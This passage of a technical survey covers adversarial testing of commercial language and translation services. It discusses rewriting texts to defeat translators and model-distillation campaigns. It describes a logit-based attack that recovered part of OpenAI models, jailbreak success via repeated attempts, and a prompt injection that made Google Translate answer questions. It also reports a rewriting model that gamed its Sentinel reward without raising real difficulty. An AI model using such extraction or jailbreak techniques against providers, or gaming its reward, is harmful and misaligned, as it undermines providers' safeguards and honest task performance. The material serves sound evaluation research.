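With these weights, the model can make up for changing a text's meaning by making the text harder to translate. Failing the similarity test subtracts 0.8 points, and lowering COMET by a further 0.16 adds them back.

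The team calculated the difficulty reward from Italian translations by two open models, Meta's NLLB and a model from the University of Helsinki. Training against the average of both worked best. On texts from the 2025 WMT competition, the average COMET score fell from 0.63 to 0.48, while grammatical errors fell from 3.45 to 1.36 per text. Llama without the extra training also removed errors, but the COMET score was 0.64. The model was trained on the 2025 texts, but the score fell similarly on unseen texts from 2024, from 0.74 to 0.54.

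The team also tried a reward that took less compute, using Sentinel, a model that predicts translation difficulty from the source text alone. Sentinel predicted that the resulting sentences would be hard to translate, but their COMET score was 0.66, slightly better than for the originals. The rewriting model had learned to raise Sentinel's difficulty predictions without making the texts harder for the translators.

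For the human evaluation, ten native German speakers rated texts and their German translations on a scale from 1 to 100. They saw the original, a rewrite by the untrained model and a rewrite by the trained one, in random order. Each person rated 30 of the 50 source texts.

| Text | Grammar | Naturalness | Translation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.75 | 67.10 | 56.51 |
| Untrained model's rewrite | 74.79 | 64.43 | 57.56 |
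| Trained model's rewrite | 67.13 | 60.01 | 41.29 |

Translation quality fell much more than grammar or naturalness, so bad English alone does not explain why the rewrites were hard to translate. The method also worked for a second target language, German, but this was not a test on a new translator, because NLLB produced the German translations and had also supplied part of the training reward.

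The raters did not judge whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. In one published example, an attempt "to flog poshness to the little people" became an attempt at "slumming it with the common folk", which is nearly the opposite. The rewrites are therefore not reliable perturbations of the originals, though this matters little for a collection of hard sentences, since each translation is compared with its new source.

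The team used the version of the model from step 2,000. With further training, the model collapsed into repeating a few phrases. By step 3,000, it rewrote a two-sentence text about Guinness as "high-five" repeated seven times, and by step 3,500 the word pair "high high" appeared 1,965 times in the rewritten collection. The reward did not prevent this because, compared with the Guinness rewrite from step 2,000, the repeated "high-five" gained about 1.15 points for difficulty and could lose at most 0.8 for meaning.

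*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) used gradients from Sentinel to change words, much as HotFlip does with a classifier. Across five languages and three translation models, a related quality score fell from 0.93 to 0.82, compared with 0.88 for simple paraphrases. The method succeeded with Sentinel where the other team's had failed, but it does not preserve meaning at all. For example, it turned a sentence about a report on Iraq into one about an old man insulting somebody at a market.

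Zogaj and colleagues did not test their rewrites on a commercial service. The rewrites often use idioms and slang, which Google says Gemini translates better, so they might work less well on Translate's new mode than on the two open models. To find out, a tester would have to send the originals and rewrites to both Translate modes and have people rate the translations.

### Recent tests of commercial translators

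Other researchers have tested commercial translators on unaltered texts. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) tested ordinary quality and ranked DeepL first on its specialised texts, followed by Systran and the European Commission's eTranslation. *ComplexityMT* (2026) included Google's paid translation interface in a study of how quality changes as texts become harder for language learners. All systems in that study were accessed between February and May 2026.

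Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Last Translation Benchmark*, asked people to write inputs that translators get wrong. One example is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate used the Czech word for female nurses, although holders of a men's record are men. Contributors also wrote rules for each input, such as one forbidding the female word, and a language model checked whether a translation met all of them. The same approach would work for the 2 + 2 example, with a rule that the output must not contain the answer.

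The table shows results on 911 of the hardest texts. The pass rates are ranges because the team used six models to check the rules. The human ratings come from a smaller sample.

| Translation by | Passed all rules | Human rating, with rules shown | COMET without a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 90.0–99.9% | 90.8 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.3–43.7% | 68.1 | 64.6 |
| Google Translate | 1.1–3.7% | 27.7 | 69.8 |
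| Lara, another commercial translator | 0.8–5.2% | | 71.0 |

These error rates are for unusually hard inputs. The team accepted an input only if all but two of up to ten displayed systems failed on it. Google Translate was one of those systems. Lara was not, but did about as badly. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also displayed, so Google Translate's low score is not simply a result of being used to select the inputs. The score applies to Translate's Gemini-based mode only if the team tested that mode.

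COMET ranked the translations in the opposite order from the human raters, placing the contributors' own translations last. Zogaj and colleagues used the same kind of score, without a reference translation, to train their model and to measure its success. Their human ratings are therefore better evidence than the fall in COMET from 0.63 to 0.48 that the rewrites are hard to translate.

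## Provider rules against copying models, and their effect on testing

Wallace and colleagues trained their own translators on the replies of Google, Bing and Systran to look for failures. A company can use the same method to catch up with a competitor. AI developers call training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs "distillation", and they routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. In 2026, US companies and the US government began to treat distillation without the owner's permission as a security threat. Their countermeasures also affect people who copy a service only to test it.

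### The accusations and the replies

In February 2026, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its reply) with its model, Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity.

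Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, contains much larger figures. The daily averages below are calculated from them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
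| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic found that some of these requests came from Moonshot's and DeepSeek's own customers. The companies had silently passed them to Claude and saved exchanges for training.

The US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI made similar accusations the same month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies believe that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

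Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. Even if the agencies meant later versions of R1 and V3, the dates for these two sources can't be right. These errors are a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly who copied what, but they do not refute the general accusation.

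China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations as groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Its spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique, pointed out that some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Stan (2026) noted in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the foreign ministry had not answered the allegations about particular companies. As far as was publicly known on 10 September, neither had the companies. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment in June.

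In July, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several researchers outside the Chinese government also doubted US claims about Moonshot's newest model, saying they saw no evidence for them. The agencies later asserted that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train the model, and OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Outsiders can't inspect the request records behind these accusations, and the American companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. The accused companies, though, would be well placed to rebut specific claims about their own training data.

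### What a test looks like to the provider

Anthropic looks for a large volume of requests on a few narrow subjects, highly repetitive wording, and content that would be valuable for training. Many robustness tests show at least the first two signs. When Liu and colleagues searched for failures in Jev, they sent up to 2,000 versions of a single text, differing only in a few added words. Someone training a model to imitate a review scorer similarly sends thousands of reviews with the same question. The three agencies also advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. A research team with a new account and a deadline might well do the same.

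Most academic tests are tiny compared with the alleged campaigns. The surrogate that Wang and colleagues used against GPT-4o needed 50 labelled texts, and Xu and colleagues used 1,968 queries per service to copy Google's and IBM's sentiment scorers on financial text. Alibaba's traffic to Claude peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 50 every second and a half.

The translation study is the exception. Wallace and colleagues had each of three services translate about 4.5 million English sentences. The total, 13.4 million, is about as many requests as Anthropic attributed to MiniMax in February, and each service received about 30 times as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. Request counts exaggerate the size of the academic test, because the sentences averaged only 143 characters, while a single coding task for a language model can run to many pages. Still, a provider that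 flagged users by request count alone would have flagged the researchers before DeepSeek.

The accounts used and the outputs collected are better evidence of whether someone is copying a model or testing it. Anthropic describes distillers using networks of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, while a research team can use one account in its own name. The distillers also wanted Claude's most valuable abilities, such as coding, reasoning and using software tools. A tester who collects "positive" and "negative" labels learns very little about how to build a competing language model.

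A provider that mistakes a tester for a distiller may block the account, which the tester will notice. It could also ruin the results less visibly by subtly altering its responses. The agencies recommend that companies do this to suspected distillers, much as Wallace and colleagues proposed for translations. If a provider changed 5% of a tester's labels at random, an attack that never works would appear to succeed on about 50 of 1,000 texts, and a surrogate trained on the same replies would learn errors that ordinary customers never see.

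Sending the unaltered texts again would expose such changes, because the labels for those texts would also vary. But the agencies list attempts to detect countermeasures among distillers' advanced tactics, so this check could make an innocent tester look more suspicious. Testers can avoid this problem by agreeing on the test with the provider beforehand, but the provider then knows which account to treat well.

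### How replies became less informative

Providers were already withholding information before this dispute. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that probabilities returned by commercial language models could reveal part of the models themselves. In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal vector g by a matrix W to get a list z with one score for each token in its vocabulary:

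z = W g

The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while g has only a few thousand numbers. The long lists of scores therefore vary much less than they could. If g had only two numbers, any third list would be a weighted sum of the first two (unless one of those was a multiple of the other). The team could count the numbers in g by collecting lists until every new one was a weighted sum of earlier ones. The same lists gave them W, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

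The services returned probabilities for only a few tokens at a time, but customers could also raise the score of any token they chose. The researchers combined these two features to reconstruct the full lists of probabilities. They recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and found that the input to that layer had 1,024 numbers in ada and 2,048 in babbage. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5-turbo would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

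The attack yielded only one layer, which is far from a working copy that testers could use as a surrogate. The changes still limited what honest customers could measure. They can also hinder surrogate tests, since He and colleagues' attacks transferred less often when their copies had learned only from labels.

More recent restrictions concern reasoning, the intermediate text that a language model produces before its answer. This text is valuable for training because it contains the steps as well as the result. Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning only in encrypted form, and customers send it back with their next message so that the model can continue from it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the service for the newest models also rejects a request if the customer has changed anything that came before the reasoning. This rule applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and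 Mythos 5.2. On four other models, it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026.

This affects tests of longer conversations. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a misspelling in the first message changes the model's third answer. The simplest experiment is to edit that message and keep the rest of the conversation the same, but the service now returns an error. The tester can have the earlier reasoning removed, but the model would normally have that reasoning when it answers. Or the tester can rerun the whole conversation with the misspelling, which takes more queries and lets the first two answers change as well. Neither option isolates the effect of the misspelling as cleanly as the simplest experiment would.

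In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that its new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, an equivalent reduction. A provider can count only the extraction it recognises, so the true reduction is smaller if some distillers have become better at hiding. The figure also concerns reasoning, which a model imitating a scorer or translator does not need. It can still learn from the final replies if the provider tolerates the requests.

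### Terms of use and the law

Providers' contracts are the first limit on copying models. Anthropic prohibits illicit distillation in its terms of service and usage policy. In its September threat report, it defined this as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to replicate a model's capabilities without authorisation. If a researcher openly collected 7,000 labels to copy a model, that would not meet the definition, but the contract may still forbid it, since a threat report does not limit what a company can enforce.

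OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 prohibited customers from using outputs to develop competing models, extracting outputs automatically, or trying to get around rate limits or protective measures. OpenAI's separate business terms made an exception for models that classify or organise data, as long as the customer did not distribute or sell them. Under that exception, a business customer could apparently train a private imitation of a labelling service but could not publish it for other testers to use. In 2025, Google's terms for the Gemini API prohibited both competing models and attempts to replicate any component of the service. The second rule could cover even a non-competing surrogate. Providers revise these terms often, so a tester needs to read and save the version in force on the day of the test.

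Anthropic runs programmes for security researchers, but in February it tightened its checks on applicants because distillers had used these programmes to open fraudulent accounts. Google's reward programme for security researchers does not cover prompt injections, such as the one that made Translate answer questions.

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that breaking such terms is usually not theft under US law. Copyright does not protect text that an AI system wrote without enough human authorship, and distillation does not copy a model's code. Trade secret law protects information that a company makes reasonable efforts to hide, but anyone with an account can get ordinary replies. Sokhansanj made an exception for hidden reasoning, though in July he saw no evidence that distillers were obtaining it in full. In September, Anthropic reported that several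 companies had obtained it in full, which strengthens the trade secret argument against them. That argument does not apply to a tester who collects labels or translations.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, carries more risk. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read it as a rule about which parts of a system a person may enter. Using permitted access for an improper purpose is generally not enough to break it. Sokhansanj concludes that ordinary violations of the terms fall outside the Act, but that evading a block with false accounts or someone else's credentials could fall within it. A tester whose account is suspended can therefore appeal safely, but could violate the Act by opening a second account under another name. Other countries have their own computer crime laws, and a provider can close an account even if the tester has broken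 no law.

### Protecting good-faith testers

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that these risks discourage research the public needs. Companies write their terms to stop misuse, but the same terms forbid much of what a safety tester has to do, and a company can suspend researchers who find embarrassing faults. The paper proposes that companies offer a legal safe harbour, promising not to sue people who test in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find, and a technical safe harbour, promising not to close these testers' accounts for such work.

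Fear of suspension has already kept the *RL-ATTACK* team from testing the most advanced models. A legal promise alone would not have helped, because the team was worried about losing access.

Providers can reasonably object that an exemption for every self-declared tester would quickly attract distillers. Anthropic says distillers most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and startup programmes. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues suggest that independent organisations, such as universities, could decide who qualifies, and that companies should give suspended researchers a proper appeal. Independent vetting would answer much of the objection, but it would favour people at well-known institutions over people like the internet forum member who investigated Google Translate.

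Vetting also leaves open what an approved tester may do. A promise that covers evaluation would not automatically cover training a copy, since a provider may fear that the copy will leak or be reused. A workable permission for surrogate tests would probably have to limit the number of queries, restrict who can use the copy, and set a deadline for deleting it. Such rules would be excessive for a surrogate trained on 50 labels, but they seem fair for one trained on millions of replies.

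*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard forms for reporting faults, company programmes that accept a broad range of flaws, and a shared system for sending each report to every provider it may concern. The shared system would be especially useful for transferred attacks, because an input that fools one translator may fool others. At present, the tester has to find the right contact at each company, with no guarantee of a reply.

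Testers of language services have mostly reported their findings to the companies, as the TextBugger and invisible-character teams did. Telling a company does not guarantee a change. Three years after Talas and Hutchings reported Perspective's hidden length limit, the documentation still did not mention it. Carlini and colleagues went further than most testers. They obtained OpenAI's approval before extracting any weights, warned every service they knew to be vulnerable, and deleted the extracted data afterwards.

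Wallace and colleagues showed similar care in 2020, although they had copied far more. They told Google, Microsoft and Systran about the attacks, shared a defence with them, and deleted both the collected translations and the imitation models. The deletion removed the danger that the copies would end up in a competing product or help someone attack the services, but it also means nobody can use the copies to settle what the published transfer rates measured. A tester could keep more of the evidence without keeping a usable translator by saving only the attacked sentences, a few hundred per service, and how the copy and the service each translated them.

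## When attack success rates of two services can be compared

In their 2020 test of three commercial translators, Wallace and colleagues reported transfer rates for targeted flips of 22% for Google, 12% for Bing and 23% for Systran. Bing's lower rate may not mean that its translator was the most robust, because the inputs for each service came from a different copy, some copies were easier to fool than others, and with only 200 sentences the difference could be partly due to chance. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out when such figures support a comparison. Their examples are attempts to trick chatbots into answering harmful requests, but the argument applies to any attack success rate.

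### What a success rate estimates

A success rate summarises one batch of attempts. Anyone comparing services wants to know something broader: how likely the attack is to succeed on other texts of the same kind. Chouldechova and colleagues call this the attack success probability and write it as α. Its value depends on:

- the goals, meaning which texts the tester starts from and which wrong outputs they want;
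- the conditions, such as the permitted edits, the service's settings and the number of attempts per text;
- the success criterion, which defines a wrong output.

The attack success rates of two services can be compared if they estimate the same quantity for each service and each test measures that quantity accurately. In a medical trial, comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another would not be valid. Enrolling more patients would make each figure more precise but would not make the two comparable.

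Attack success rates of two services can be compared only if the test texts fit the stated goal, even when both services receive identical texts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that were supposed to break AI providers' rules. Of the ten about political activities, they found one that clearly broke OpenAI's rules, seven that were borderline and two that were clearly allowed. A chatbot that answers the two allowed requests is working properly, but the test counts each answer as a successful attack. A sentiment test has the same fault if it includes reviews on which human readers disagree.

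### Unequal numbers of attempts

Suppose an attack has probability p of succeeding on a text each time the tester tries it. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so K independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If an attack has a 1% chance of success on each attempt (p = 0.01) and is tried 392 times (K = 392), the probability that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98.

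Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Llama 2, a chatbot from Meta. One attack collected 392 replies to each request, using 49 settings, and submitted the most promising one to the judge. The other attack got a single reply. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, but Chouldechova and colleagues point out that these figures measure different things and can't show which attack is better. When they repeated part of the experiment with one reply per request, the success rate stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings. Most of the advantage that Huang and colleagues had attributed to the settings came from the many attempts.

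Repeating a request without changing it can be a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each and got at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests. In a survey that allowed a similar number of attempts, the best of 17 purpose-built attacks reached 88% on that model, and many stayed below 60%. Because the two tests used different judges, the gap between 83% and 88% is weak evidence that the best purpose-built attack works better than repetition.

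A tester can't use the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n to convert an average success rate from one attempt to n attempts, because p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, differs between texts. Suppose an attack always works on 20 of 100 reviews sent to service A and never on the rest, while on service B each attempt has a 20% chance of working on any review. With one attempt per review, the attack's success rate is 20% on both services. With ten attempts, it is still 20% on A but 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, on B.

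The attack success rates of two services can be compared safely only if both services were given the same number of attempts, because a rate for one attempt can't be reliably converted into a rate for several. The attack on GPT-4o that learned from 50 labels succeeded on 40.8% of tweets with one attempt and 63.7% with five. If all tweets had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, five attempts would have succeeded on 92.7%.

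### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge can miss a real success or count a failed attack as a success. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge recognises. Let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of real failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Real successes make up a share α of all attempts and real failures a share 1 − α, so:

expected measured rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

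Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally weak and the judge is equally accurate on both:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate, α | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected measured rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge misses more successes on A and counts more failures as successes on B, so B looks 14 points weaker. Testing more texts would not help, because the measured rates would only get closer to 0.46 and 0.60. The tester has to measure the judge's errors separately for each service.

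Tests of commercial language services can also count failed attacks as successes. In the 2024 study that gave translation systems instructions to answer questions, the judge classified 65% of one service's outputs as answers, although nearly all of them were probably translations. TextBugger's sentiment test counted every changed label as a success, but editing a review can change its actual sentiment and make the new label correct. The attack edited far more words per review on IBM than on Amazon, so it had more chances to do this on IBM.

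*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how often judge models make mistakes. People labelled 6,642 chatbot replies from four open models under five attacks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four judge models were right only 57% of the time on average (a figure caption gives 53%). Their accuracy also depended on which chatbot they judged. One judge correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1's replies to unaltered requests, but 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

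Judges may still do better than chance across all replies, because this test left out most of the obvious refusals, which judges get right. People labelled only replies that another judge model had already called harmful. These replies are the ones that produce a high success rate, though, and people considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. The paper prints 78% beside that number, but it also reports that labels became rarer towards the harmful end of the scale, so the percentages are probably swapped.

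The paper corrects success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of its claimed successes that are real. This removes false alarms but does not restore the successes that the judge missed. In the example above, the precision is 0.83 for A and 0.75 for B, which gives corrected rates of 0.38 and 0.45. The two equally weak systems still look different. Solving the formula for α does better:

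α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.50 for both. To estimate the two error rates, people have to check some replies the judge marked as failures and some it marked as successes. If the judge is close to guessing, TPR and FPR are nearly equal, so the denominator (TPR − FPR) is close to zero and the result is useless.

The more attempts an attack makes, the more likely a judge is to report at least one false success. If a judge wrongly reports a success on 1% of failed attempts, then 100 failed attempts will produce at least one false success 63% of the time. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In the paper's main example, it had the highest success rate before correction for judge errors and the lowest after it. Collecting several apparent successes for each request, instead of stopping at the first, made the results more reliable.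 Adding judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong.

### Three translators and 200 sentences

The transfer rates for Google, Bing and Systran have different denominators if they follow Wallace and colleagues' definition, because each is a percentage of the inputs that fooled that service's own copy. Ranking services by these rates can therefore put them in the wrong order. Suppose 20 of 200 sentences fool one service's copy, and 10 of those also fool the service. The transfer rate is 50%, but only 5% of the 200 sentences fooled the service. If 180 of the 200 sentences fool another service's copy and 45 of those also fool that service, the transfer rate is only 25%, but 22.5% of the 200 sentences fooled the service.

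The end-to-end rate avoids this problem. It is the share of all 200 sentences that led to a successful attack on the service, which for Google is 87.5% × 22% = 19.3%. If the team instead divided by 200, as the published figures suggest, those figures are already end-to-end rates. The table shows both possibilities with 95% Wilson confidence intervals. Such an interval contains the true value in about 95% of repeated tests.

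| Targeted flips | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the copy | 87.5% | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Published transfer rate | 22.0% | 12.0% | 23.0% |
| End-to-end rate, by the stated definition | 19.3% | 9.5% | 17.7% |
| 95% interval | 14–25% | 6–14% | 13–24% |
| End-to-end rate, if the team divided by 200 | 22.0% | 12.0% | 23.0% |
| 95% interval | 17–28% | 8–17% | 18–29% |

Two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the rates is too large to be a likely accident. It is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. For rates p₁ and p₂, each from n texts, this is approximately:

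p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

By the stated definition, Google's rate is 3 to 17 percentage points above Bing's, and Systran's is 1 to 15 points above Bing's. Google's rate could be from 6 points below Systran's to 9 points above it, so the test doesn't show which is higher.

Dividing by 200 leads to the same conclusions. Making three comparisons also increases the probability that at least one difference arises by chance. Under a stricter standard that allows for this, Bing still differs from Google, but by the stated definition it only just differs from Systran. Wallace and colleagues used the same 200 sentences for all three services, so a sentence-by-sentence comparison could be more precise, but it would need results they did not publish.

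Flips made on Bing's copy fooled Bing less often than flips made on the other copies fooled Google and Systran. Bing may have been more robust, or its copy may have been a worse guide to its weaknesses. The nonsense attack does not support a general ranking. Its end-to-end rates by the stated definition are about 15% for Google, 13% for Bing and 10% for Systran, and none of these differences is clear. To separate the effect of the service from the effect of the copy, a tester could send the inputs from all three copies to all three services. If Bing had the lowest rate in each of the three sets, a poor copy could not fully explain Bing's lower rate.

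### Small tests and rare failures

Confidence intervals are wide with only 20 texts. TextHacker, the label-only attack on Amazon's sentiment service, succeeded on 15 of 20 reviews (75%), with a 95% interval from 53% to 89%. The two older attacks each succeeded on 13 reviews (65%), with an interval from 43% to 82%. A tester would need about 330 texts per attack to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 75% and 65%.

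A test with no failures also has a confidence interval. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper 95% confidence limit, which is roughly 3/n. The exact limit is 14% for 20 texts and 0.57% for 520.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a clean result should change our beliefs. Suppose a service's failure rate is either p₁ or a lower rate p₀. After n tests without a failure, the odds of the higher rate are multiplied by:

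((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))^n

With 520 texts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, the result is 0.07, so the higher rate becomes much less likely. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it is 0.77, so we learn little from the test. Showing that one service fails half as often as another requires even more texts. Kaur estimates that a tester needs about 4,670 texts per service to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1% and 0.5%.

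Rare failures can matter for a service with heavy traffic. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, so a failure rate of 0.01% would have meant 50,000 errors daily. At that rate, a test of 520 texts would find no errors about 95% of the time. Such a result also sets no limit on failures in ordinary traffic unless the tester has reason to think that the test texts are similar to that traffic.

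These calculations assume independent texts. If a test contains groups of m similar texts whose results have a correlation of ρ, Kaur approximates the equivalent number of independent texts by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The test of the phrase that made Bing drop text combined ten openings with ten endings to make 100 sentences. If results for sentences with the same ending had a correlation of 0.1, the 100 sentences would be equivalent to about 53 independent ones, and fewer if sentences with the same opening also had correlated results.

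Queries within one search are not independent, because each depends on earlier replies, so a success rate counts each text as one trial. The search on Jev therefore had 180 trials, although it sent up to 2,000 queries for each text.

### The same inputs for every service

The simplest way to match conditions is to send every service the same finished texts. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), or AdvGLUE, is a collection made for this purpose. Its creators applied 14 attacks to standard language tasks, such as judging sentiment, and had crowd workers check the altered texts. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, sent 576 AdvGLUE texts and 38,054 from a successor collection to each of 121 language models, once per text. The robustness score is the average of a model's accuracy on the two collections:

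| Name in the ranking | Model tested | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 77.2 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 62.6 |
| Claude-4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.6 |

The names in the ranking could mislead a customer, since three of the four models are smaller or cheaper members of their families. Differences of one or two points may also be due to chance. Half the score comes from a collection of 576 texts, on which an accuracy near 70% is uncertain by about four points either way. The score measures accuracy under attack, so it also counts mistakes the models would have made on unaltered texts.

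One result suggests that identical inputs don't guarantee a valid measurement. Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.9, while a version retrained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.6. Deniz and colleagues conclude that the retraining destroyed the model's robustness, but 2.6 is far below the score from guessing between two or three labels, which would get at least a third of the answers right. The retrained model also scored 10.0 on a separate test with changes in style and typos, compared with 79.4 for the original. It may often have failed to give a usable label, perhaps because its reasoning reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. This would still be a defect in the model, but the attacks wouldn't have caused it.

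Fixed inputs usually make a service look too robust, because nobody has searched for that service's weaknesses. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues on 12 defences for language models. For most of these defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero, but attacks designed for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time. The bias also differs between services. A provider may have trained its model on a public collection of test texts, and the altered texts may work better against models similar to those that the collection's creators attacked. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep some test texts private.

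A filter's threshold can affect the comparison as much as its model does. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent the same four datasets to five commercial moderation services in 2024. They used existing texts instead of attacking each service. The table gives the results on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of implicit hate speech. The last column gives the probability that a random hateful text scores higher than a random harmless one, a measure that does not depend on the threshold.

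| Service | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful text scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33.2% | 5.6% | 87.2% |
| Google | 35.5% | 39.1% | 65.0% |
| Amazon | 51.9% | 7.2% | 79.2% |
| Microsoft | 63.9% | 16.4% | 67.0% |
| Perspective | 75.4% | 1.2% | 82.9% |

Google's service missed far less hate speech than Perspective, but it also flagged 39.1% of harmless texts, and Perspective was much better at telling the two kinds apart. Lowering Perspective's threshold would catch more hate speech but also cause more false alarms. A fair comparison of missed detections therefore sets each threshold so that the services flag the same share of harmless texts. OpenAI's row should be read with caution because its two error rates imply an accuracy of 80.6% on this balanced collection, while the paper reports 70.3%.

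The services also divide hate speech into different categories. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues chose the categories that best matched each dataset and used the highest score among them, so a service with more matching categories had more chances to flag a text, rightly or wrongly. The ranking also depends on the texts. On a collection of longer, explicit comments, Amazon was the most accurate at 92.2%, followed by Perspective at 87.8%, while OpenAI reached 78.6%.

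### Inputs from one surrogate

A tester can also search for texts that make one surrogate fail, then send those texts to every service. All services again receive the same texts, but the texts reflect the surrogate's weaknesses, so the service most similar to the surrogate will tend to look the weakest.

Phang, Chen and colleagues studied this kind of bias in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) by using 18 different models to select difficult test texts. Stronger selecting models produced harder tests, but the choice of selecting model could considerably change the ranking of the tested models. In smaller experiments with texts that people had written to fool a particular model, that model performed disproportionately badly. The selection also favoured texts on which human annotators disagreed, so the comparison depended heavily on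 texts without a clear right answer.

Using several unrelated surrogates reduces the bias, particularly if the tester reports the results for each one separately. If service A fails more often than service B on the inputs from every surrogate, A's similarity to one of them is unlikely to explain the gap. Averaging the results would hide any differences between surrogates. A surrogate trained on one service's outputs is a poor choice for comparing that service with others, because the training is meant to make the surrogate similar to that service.

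### An attack adapted to each service

A real attacker usually targets one service and adapts to it, so searching for attacks on each service separately gives the most realistic picture of its weaknesses. The resulting success rates may not be fair to compare, because the search method may suit one service better than another. For example, a search guided by the scores a service returns will work less well if the service rounds them, even if its model is no more robust. Spending an extra week attacking one service can also raise the success rate against it.

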